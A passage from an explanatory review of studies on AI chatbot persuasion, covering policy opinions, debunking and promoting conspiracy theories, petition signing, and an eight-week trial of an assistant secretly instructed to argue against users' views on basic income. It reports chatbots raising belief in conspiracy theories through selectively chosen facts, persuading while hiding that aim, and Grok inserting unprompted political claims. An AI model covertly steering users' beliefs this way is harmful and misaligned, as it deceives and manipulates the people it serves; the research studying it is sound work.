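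The AI's lead over human persuaders also depended on how much people agreed at the start. It was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement (only a quarter of participants agreed less) and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The ceiling problem could explain all of this difference. Suppose the first group started at 30 and the second at 70, and that each persuader closes its own fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 100. The first group has 70 points left and the second has 30, so both the AI's effect and its lead would be 2.3 times as large in the first group, close to the observed ratio of 2.4.

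However, supporters may still have had room to move. Someone who starts at 70 could rise by the 13 points or so that the AI typically achieved, and only someone who starts above 87 would hit the top of the scale. If most people at the 75th percentile started well below 87, then part of the pattern is a real difference in how supporters and opponents respond. The researchers say only that the lack of room may be part of the explanation.

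The scale's upper limit can't explain the AI's higher conversion rate. Everyone in that comparison, whether they talked to an AI or a person, began on the opposing side and had at least half the scale left to move up.

Much of the change in people's views was temporary. In the first British study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the study that compared AI with humans, 2,782 participants rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance. Since so little of the effect remained on average, most of the people who had changed sides had probably changed back. The researchers argue that an effect still visible after months is unlikely to come from participants telling them what they wanted to hear. This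 is a reasonable argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for the 11 points that disappeared.

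## Chatbots that disputed conspiracy theories and misconceptions

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of AI persuasion than housing or immigration policy. Psychologists have attributed belief in them to motivated reasoning and distrust of official sources, and a believer can treat any denial as part of the cover-up. Earlier attempts at correction had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers. If communication mostly reinforces what people already think, chatbots should fail to change believers' minds.

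### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 people who believed one. Participants described the theory in their own words and explained what evidence had convinced them. An AI model condensed each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with one group over three rounds, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Everyone rated the statement again afterwards.

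The chatbot had each person's rating and explanation, and instructions to build its case on the person's own reasoning, so it could answer the evidence that mattered to that person. In a similar later experiment, for example, a chatbot explained that the flag on the moon stood out straight because it had a rod along its top edge.

Belief fell by about 20%, or 16 points for someone who started at 80. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. These effects probably look so large partly because the experiments included only believers, whose starting ratings were all in the upper half of the scale. Those ratings varied less than a general sample's would, so the same shift equals more standard deviations.

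In the first experiment, the effect had hardly changed two months later. By contrast, the effect of the British policy chatbots had shrunk by more than half after one month. One possible reason is that people keep hearing new arguments for the other side of a policy debate after the experiment, while someone who has learned that a rod held out the flag on the moon has lost a reason to believe the landing was a hoax.

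In 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data that September. The main analyses now covered 2,044 believers, but the average fall in belief was still about 20% and was present after two months.

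The same group of researchers ran most of the follow-up experiments, so independent replications are especially valuable. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's AI Trials Observatory (November 2026) gives an average reduction of 0.45 SD over nine trials, which is well below the 2024 figures but several times Coppock's rule of thumb of 0.1 SD for an article or advertisement.

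### What made the conversations work

A chatbot might persuade believers because its evidence is good, because they think a machine is impartial, or because it is patient and friendly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

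| Experiment | What participants received | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | The same, after a warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | The same, presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | A chatbot told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies of about half the length | 13.8 |
| First | A chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
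| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | A single message answering the person's own reasons | 11.8 |
| Second | A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under that ban, the chatbot still told people their theory was false, but relied on analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. Lin and colleagues had found a similar drop when they stopped their election chatbots from using facts.

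The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the whole effect. It therefore can't rule out that seeming neutral, for instance, adds 2 or 3 points.

The amount of information seemed to matter less than in the British experiments. The chatbot with shorter replies made about a third fewer claims and was no less persuasive, and a single message had roughly four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation. Both the shorter replies and the single message still addressed the reasons the person had given. This tailoring differs from matching a message to someone's age or party, which added little in the political experiments.

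If the evidence is the main reason people change their minds, it should also persuade people who think it comes from a human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

### Breaking news and disputed elections

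Chatbots can draw on decades of material when they argue about the moon landings, but on much less when a conspiracy theory is only a few days old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within two weeks of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

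Compared with a conversation about something else, the chatbot lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it by about a point. Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the chatbot relied more on urging caution until the facts came out. The effects were smaller than those for older theories, as one would expect if the chatbot persuades people mainly with evidence, though the participants and theories also differed.

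The researchers later asked the same people about new events. After a second apparent attempt on Trump's life, those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden from most people. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the chatbot had no detectable effect on what participants believed about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

Beliefs about election fraud are closer to the partisan loyalties that Lazarsfeld and Zaller studied. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Chatbots that checked each person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, though theirs also had the most room to fall. In *Short Dialogues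 with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that the method also works on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice.

### Chatbots can also spread conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued either for it or against it.

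With Openai's standard GPT-4o, the chatbot arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points, and the one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, a difference in size that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while the reduction was still about 11. True statements could still mislead because the chatbot picked suggestive facts and left out their context.

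Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points.

These participants began close to the middle of the scale, so the increases show that a chatbot can give undecided people a false belief, but not that it can convert sceptics or make believers more certain.

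The new beliefs were also easy to undo. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims after the experiment, average belief fell below its starting level. One participant's belief in a theory about chemtrails, the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and dropped to 10 after the second. Ratings that swing this far in one sitting may reflect the latest argument a person has heard more than a settled opinion.

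### When the chatbot seems to take sides

*Just the Facts* and Boissin and colleagues suggest that the source matters less than the evidence. *Just the Facts* pooled its second experiment with the two from 2024 and found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by 10.7 points.

A source that seems politically hostile is a bigger obstacle. The participants in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment each held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

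- people who read no warning;
- people who read a general warning that AI can be biased;
- people who read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed;
- people who read the same claim together with details of how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had supported that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points in the third group and 0.86 in the fourth, which is 23% and 28% less than without a warning. The general warning made no detectable difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% in the fourth group.

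Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more rather than disengaging, as theories of motivated reasoning predict. People therefore seem to care more about which side the speaker is on than about whether it is a machine.

Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained when participants had read a warning moments earlier. But in ordinary politics, people may hear for years that a chatbot favours the other party, and some of them will never ask it about politics.

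### A changed mind or lower confidence?

In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard conversation. On this scale, 50 means "uncertain", so the average participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false.

However, the average combines many people who did not change their minds with others who changed a lot. In the first experiment, the researchers coded written explanations from 1,058 people who had talked to the chatbots that used facts. Of these, 474 had not lowered their rating, so the others must have dropped by roughly 20 points or more on average. In the second experiment, 23.1% of those who began above 50 ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of the control group. So the conversation moved about 22 in every 100 believers from belief to disbelief, though some may only have gone from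 slightly above 50 to slightly below.

The statement that participants rated often included the evidence they had cited, so some might have lowered their rating because they conceded a detail, even though they still believed in the conspiracy. The researchers left the evidence out of the statement for some participants, and their belief still fell by 13.3 points, so conceding details doesn't fully explain the drop.

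Doubting a conspiracy theory is also different from accepting the official account. In the Trump experiment, Costello and colleagues found no clear increase in trust in the official explanation, perhaps because one barely existed yet. In the Kirk experiment, trust rose by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation.

People can change what they are willing to say in public without changing what they believe. In the last of their experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. Willingness to spread the theory fell on average even among people whose belief in it had not fallen. Some of them may have become more careful about their reputation.

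### Are before-and-after ratings enough?

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that researchers have defined persuasion too narrowly. Most trials compare ratings taken shortly before and after a conversation. Wardle et al. want to know whether people later behave differently and start checking information in new ways. They also object that a trial can't hold the treatment constant, because each participant has a different conversation with the chatbot.

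Wardle and colleagues cite transcripts of the 2024 experiments in which some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible. One told it that it believed anything written down, and others said that liberals program all chatbots. The researchers worry that the experience may have reinforced these people's beliefs, or put them off AI more generally, even though the average result looked like a success.

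The objection that conversations vary is the weaker one. Psychotherapy conversations also vary between patients, but a randomized trial can still measure whether being offered therapy helps. Researchers can change the chatbot's instructions to find out what matters, as *Just the Facts* did. For example, Wardle and colleagues noticed that the 2024 chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as affirming what people said. When the later experiment instructed the chatbot to inform rather than persuade, it did much less to build rapport but was no less effective.

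The two-month follow-up also partly addresses the complaint about short-term change, but it used the same kind of questionnaire. None of these experiments tracked what participants later read, shared or did in their daily lives.

Angry replies in the transcripts also don't show that anyone's belief grew stronger. Researchers could test for that by comparing the share of participants whose belief ratings rose after the debunking conversation with the share whose ratings rose in the control group. In *Just the Facts*, average belief fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. This makes widespread backfire unlikely, but a small group could still have become more convinced.

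The transcripts are better evidence about who would talk to these chatbots voluntarily. One participant wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses," and could have ended the chat if it had not been part of a paid study.

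## Chatbots that asked people to sign petitions and donate

People can agree with a cause without acting on it, and most of the experiments described so far recorded only opinions, so they couldn't detect mobilization. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded both opinions and actions, using real petitions and real money. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments, one in September 2025 and the other in March 2026.

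### What counted as a signature

Each experiment used eight petitions from organizations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Woodland Trust, and six of the petitions appeared in both experiments. One called for a voting system in which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. Others opposed facial recognition or called on the government to let asylum seekers work.

Participants rated their support for one of the petitions and for the organization behind it on seven-point scales. About four-fifths of them then talked to a model such as GPT-4.1, Grok 4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, the control group, talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes. Everyone then rated their support again and had the chance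 to sign.

Participants who wanted to sign a petition had to go to a separate page, enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization, and click a button. They could give up at any stage, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The signatures went to the real petitions.

This measure is more demanding than asking people whether they would sign, because anyone who signed only to please the researchers also had to accept a campaign group's emails. However, the researchers did not store the names and addresses, so invented ones would presumably have counted too.

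### Effects on actions and opinions

The table compares people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with the control group.

| Outcome | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's sponsor rather than elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 percentage points | not measured |
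| Clicks in a tedious fundraising task, out of 100 | +2.3 | not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 SD with facts about the issue, +0.07 SD with randomly chosen instructions | +0.15 SD |
| Support for the organization | measured, but not comparable here | +0.18 SD |

Every 100 conversations produced about 13 extra signatures in 2025 and 20 in 2026. Opinions also moved modestly, by 0.15 SD, which is only slightly more than Coppock's rule of thumb for the effect of an opinion article. Some of the causes, such as protecting trees, have few determined opponents, so there may have been less opinion to change than in the experiments on immigration or housing.

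In the 2025 experiment, the chatbots had less effect on acts that required more money or effort. Participants could leave money with the petition's sponsor or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, at no cost to themselves. The chatbots raised the share who left it with the sponsor by almost as much as they raised the share who signed. Donating meant giving up part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the chatbots raised the average donation by only 8p. In the fundraising task, each click on the screen earned the organization 3p, and the chatbots added an average of 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p. That increase depended partly on a petition about child poverty, and without that petition the difference could have been due to chance.

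Cost may not be the only reason, because the chatbots had instructions to get signatures, not donations or clicks. Claude raised far more for Save the Children in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, where its goal was to get donations.

The larger effect on signing in 2026 is also hard to attribute to any one change, because the researchers replaced most of the models and two of the petitions, and added instructions designed to prompt action. The new instructions probably explain only part of the increase. Chatbots that relied on facts about the issue were given the same kind of instructions in both years, and their effect also rose, from about 12 extra signatures per 100 people to 16.

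The control group had no conversation about the petition, so all these figures include the effect of spending several minutes on the subject and being urged to sign. A human volunteer might have collected many of the same signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that the chatbots' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. But the experiments in that review varied widely, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

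### Different instructions worked for opinions and signatures

If chatbots get signatures by changing opinions, those that raise support for a petition the most should also collect the most signatures. The 2025 experiment tested 15 versions of the chatbot, combining five models with three kinds of persuasive instructions. Across them, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 would mean that the two effects rose together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Across the eight sets of instructions in the 2026 experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

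Chatbots told to provide facts about the issue were better at changing opinions but not at collecting signatures. In 2025, they raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for chatbots given instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. The two groups collected about the same number of extra signatures, 12 and 13 per 100 people respectively. In 2026, providing facts was again among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures, 16.2 extra per 100 people, compared with an average of about 20 for the other instructions.

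Those other instructions drew on psychological research into what leads people to act on their views, and one set let the model combine all the approaches. That set worked best, adding 23.7 signatures per 100 people, but every set added signatures, and the best and worst differed by only 7.5 points. The effects on support varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. So at least one set barely changed opinions but still added at least 16 signatures per 100 people, which is hard to explain except as mobilization.

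Participants also rated how much they had learned. Versions of the chatbot with higher ratings changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026. The correlations with signing petitions were slightly negative and could have been due to chance. The link with opinions may partly run the other way, because being persuaded may make people feel that they learned a lot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gives a similar warning about its own participants' ratings of the AI. The results for the different instructions are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

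The two correlations near zero don't rule out a moderately strong relationship in either case, because both come from small samples. With only 15 versions of the chatbot, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. With eight sets of instructions, 0.18 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.8.

The signing results also contain random error. About 430 people talked to each version of the chatbot in 2025, so the measured share who signed could easily be 4 points too high or too low. This error would hide any pattern if the true differences between versions were only a few points. The effects on support varied more, which made a pattern easier to find.

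The comparison between facts and other instructions has less of this weakness because it pools thousands of people. The researchers also planned it in advance for the 2026 experiment, after noticing the pattern in 2025. It gives good evidence that the best way to change someone's opinion isn't the best way to get a signature. But facts did clearly worse at getting signatures in only one of the two experiments, and even there they increased signing substantially.

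This limits what the British policy experiments can show about getting people to act. A campaign relying on their results would choose a chatbot that supplies a lot of information, which works well for changing opinions on housing policy but may not be the best way to get petition signatures.

### Who changed their minds and who signed

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked separately at people who had supported the petition before the conversation and people who had not. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among non-supporters and increased action mostly among existing supporters. They thus seem to have both persuaded people who were unconvinced and mobilized people who already agreed.

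The election chatbots produced a similar pattern among Americans, but the only evidence that they mobilized people was what participants said about voting, whereas the petition experiments recorded people's actions.

In the 2025 experiment, however, "non-supporters" were all those who started at 5 or below on the seven-point scale, including firm opponents, people with no view and people who mildly agreed at 5. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 on facial recognition has formed an opinion, and someone who moves from 5 to 6 already had one, but neither has changed sides. The split shows that chatbots can move people who are not yet convinced, but not how many opponents changed sides.

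Supporters had started near the top of the scale, so the ceiling problem could produce half of this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not account for the split. Still, a scale with so little room at the top measures reinforcement poorly, and some supporters may have become more committed without their scores showing it.

The finding that the extra signatures came mostly from supporters is more secure, because the limit on ratings can't explain it. Someone may have believed for years that asylum seekers should be allowed to work, but never come across a petition about it. A chatbot could get her to sign by leading her to one, without changing her opinion.

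A single kind of influence could also produce both results. Suppose a chatbot gives everybody the same small push towards a petition. A man whose rating rises from 2 to 3 has visibly changed his mind but is still very unlikely to sign. A woman who starts at 6 may need only that push to sign, while her rating stays at 6. The researchers would then find changed opinions among non-supporters and extra signatures among supporters.

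But that explanation doesn't fit the results for the different instructions. Some instructions left average opinion almost unchanged. If they had worked by raising everyone's opinion, the non-supporters should have moved, since they had plenty of room on the scale. Together, the two findings support separate routes more strongly than either would alone.

The analysis by prior support was exploratory in both experiments. It needs a replication that specifies the groups beforehand and separates opponents from people with no view. The choice of petitions also matters, because most of the ten were for left-wing causes, such as reducing economic inequality, or causes that hardly anyone opposes, such as care for disabled children. A petition to cut immigration or lower taxes might attract a different mix of supporters and opponents.

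Existing supporters are the obvious people for a petition campaign to approach. Converting an opponent adds one signature, the same as mobilizing a supporter, whereas in an election it would count double because it also takes a vote from the other side.

### Would the same people vote?

Signing a petition is easier than voting. Participants were paid for their time and could sign within minutes of the conversation, without leaving their chair. The effect of the conversation only had to last until they signed. A voter who feels inspired by a conversation may have to remember it a week later and then find time to go to a polling station.

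Chatbots may have less effect when the act is harder. Their effects on donations and clicking were smaller, and in the fundraising experiment with Save the Children, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating a few months later. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively easy and don't claim that the results would carry over to harder ones.

No experiment seems to have matched conversations with a persuasive chatbot to official records of who voted. The closest are two experiments on chatbots that explained the ballot without taking sides.

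In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied California voters before the November 2024 election. They gave about half of their 1,463 participants a chatbot that answered questions using the official voter guide, and gave the rest a digital copy of the guide. The questions were about three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control, and penalties for theft and drug crimes.

People with the chatbot cut their error rate on the difficult questions from 24.3% to 10.6%. They were also more likely to look up measures other than the one the researchers had assigned them. A week later, when they had to answer without help, the advantage had gone.

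The chatbot did not detectably increase turnout. Among the 901 people in the voting analysis, those who had used it were 0.7 percentage points less likely to say they had voted on their assigned measure and 2.3 points less likely to say they had voted for president. The margins of error were about 4.5 and 3.5 points, so both differences could have been due to chance. The results rule out an increase in turnout as large as the increase in petition signing, but not an increase of one point.

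The experiment had little room to show mobilization, because 92.6% of the comparison group said they had voted for president. That group also had a voter guide, so the result shows only that the chatbot did no better than the guide. The chatbot was not designed to urge anyone to vote. Participants also reported their own turnout, and some may have said they voted when they had not.

The other experiment, described in Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, tested an AI voter guide on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election cycle. People who used the guide became more likely to say they intended to vote than people who used their preferred source of election information. They also became less hostile towards the other party.

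The two results are compatible, since a chatbot could raise intentions to vote without raising turnout. The comparison groups also differed. One looked at their preferred source, which may be less informative than the official guide the other read. The Stanford team now plans to test an assistant from the nonprofit VoteMate that answers questions about a voter's actual ballot.

Survey experiments and real campaigns can produce very different results. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports on an experiment, without AI, that tested a campaign to raise confidence in elections among conservative voters in Texas during the 2024 presidential election. Similar messages had greatly increased trust in survey experiments, but the campaign did not increase turnout or general confidence in elections.

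CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that some campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the midterm elections, to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Before the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, the group Defend Our Courts and the company Convos had a chatbot text voters in support of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, they targeted voters they had identified as undecided. If the petition results also apply to election campaigns, conversations with undecided voters should be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act.

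Taylor won easily. The win alone can't show whether the texts helped, but the campaign does show how few people reply. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 100 people. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives similar figures from another company, Vector Political. About 5 to 10% of people respond to its texts, and 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more, which is 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted. Even payment may not persuade many people to take part. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit for their paid experiment, and 4,423 enrolled.

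With so few conversations, even a very persuasive chatbot would have a small effect on turnout. Suppose, very generously, that each of 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin raised a person's chance of voting by 20 percentage points, as much as the chatbots raised petition signing in 2026. That would produce 2,000 extra votes, or 0.2 percentage points of turnout among a million people.

By comparison, Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports that one set of letters raised turnout by 0.6 points in an earlier election for the same court. A more political set had no clear effect, but it went to people who were already more than twice as likely to vote. The letters had an advantage over a chatbot because they could work without a reply. The first text in an AI campaign may have the same advantage, since it could remind people to vote even if they never answer it.

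## A chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks

The company behind a popular chatbot could instruct it to slip political arguments into its answers. Unlike a campaign that texts voters, the company wouldn't have to get strangers to reply, because people already bring the chatbot questions every day. Fears of this grew in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

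Velez and colleagues tested a much subtler form of persuasion. They suspected that survey experiments could either overstate or understate how persuasive AI is. Such experiments guarantee a persuasive conversation, which ordinary life does not. But they also rely on a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and people may trust an assistant they have used for weeks, which can also return to a subject many times.

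### The assistant and the three groups

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search and voice features like commercial chatbots have. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless a user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The participants were registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who already used AI could import a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do everyday tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip. Average trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

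In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- a control group of 1,106, who used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks;
- a covert group of 1,422, whose assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income;
- a single-conversation group of 632, who used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

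The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to bring up basic income only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation. The assistant could mention it as one idea under discussion and add a sentence or two for or against it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topics they liked.

About 7% of participants had no view either way, and the researchers chose a side for them at random. For everyone else in the covert group, the assistant was meant to argue against their existing view. Nobody had an assistant that argued for the view they already held, so the experiment can't show whether covertly strengthening a view would be easier than changing it.

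The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. American politicians rarely discuss it, so few voters have a settled opinion, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote the policy. A nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### A small effect, and possibly none

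The table shows the effects on opinion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It compares the covert group with both other groups, because everyone in those two groups had the same ordinary assistant until the final survey.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of basic income, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
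| Hypothetical yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is about the size that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for a single campaign advertisement in 2016, and it is barely distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a one-sided test, which they had committed to in advance and which can detect only a shift in the intended direction. The ordinary confidence interval just touches zero. Seven surveys taken during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign that one was building.

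The evidence that the effect was small is much stronger than the evidence that it existed. Even the top of the interval, 0.07 SD, is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The yes-or-no item is less precise, so the experiment can't rule out a shift of 3 points on it.

### The effect on people who saw an argument

The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had done so with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, the share had reached 60%. They estimate that reaching 60% without those additions would have taken 11 more weeks. Overall, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

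The figure of 0.034 SD is therefore an average that includes many people who never saw an argument. This is an *intent-to-treat effect*, which compares everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone who was not, whether or not the treatment reached them. A company would care about this figure because it estimates how much opinion would move among all its users if the company changed the hidden instruction. It doesn't measure how much an argument moved someone who read it.

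Comparing people who saw an argument with people who didn't would give a misleading answer to that second question. People who ask a chatbot about redundancy pay probably differ from people who ask it for recipes, and may already think differently about basic income. The usual solution is to compare the randomized groups and divide the intent-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure between them.

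Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The average shift across the whole group was 0.034 SD. If the shift came entirely from the 51% who heard such an argument because of the instruction, their average shift was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.067 SD. Velez and colleagues report 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

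This is a *complier average causal effect*, the average effect on people who receive the treatment if assigned to it but not otherwise. The calculation assumes the hidden instruction changed opinions only through the conversations that counted as exposure. Some mentions of basic income didn't count because the assistant failed to argue its assigned side. If those mentions also changed opinions, 0.068 is an overestimate.

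The rarity of the arguments only partly explains why the covert effect was so small. If the 51% of people who heard an argument had moved as far as people did in the open conversation (0.36 SD), the group average would have been about 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Incomplete exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker effect on the people reached for a factor of about five.

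The covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the British finding that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the obstacle. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers gave half of the users an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and gave the other half one that presented a balanced account. They paid everyone to discuss the subject. The covert argument moved opinion by 0.17 SD, two and a half times the estimate for people who heard about basic income. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and too small to detect after nine. The comparison is loose because the subjects differ and the researchers had not registered this test in advance, but it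 suggests that a hidden instruction can work when the user is already talking about the subject.

Timing also exaggerates the gap between the open and covert effects, because participants gave their opinions minutes after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert one. Among people whose conversations had offered a chance to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or about 0.14 SD for those reached. People with such recent chances were not a random subset, so this is only weak evidence that the effect faded.

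The researchers cancelled another survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted. If it shrank by about 40%, as the social media result did in three weeks, about 0.2 SD would remain, which is still three times the covert effect on people who heard an argument. Some of the 0.36 SD may also have come from participants giving the answers they thought were wanted, which is much less likely when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them.

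Velez and colleagues also checked whether people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were persuaded more. They split participants into thirds by how often their earlier conversations would have prompted a mention. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, yet the top third was no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition. If every conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, which the experiment was too small to detect.

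### What users noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (0.11 SD each). The open conversation had much larger effects, raising the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 SD and the sense of bias by 1.28 SD.

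Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially. Their evidence is suggestive at best. All four differences only just pass the usual threshold for significance. The covert group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payment for ten conversations would have hidden some loss of interest. A determined company might also accept a drop of about a tenth of a standard deviation in willingness to continue.

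### What a real company might do differently

The experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Opinions on basic income are easy to move, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Voters would probably be harder to move on abortion or in a presidential election. The researchers also paid people to keep chatting and added features that steered them towards economics.

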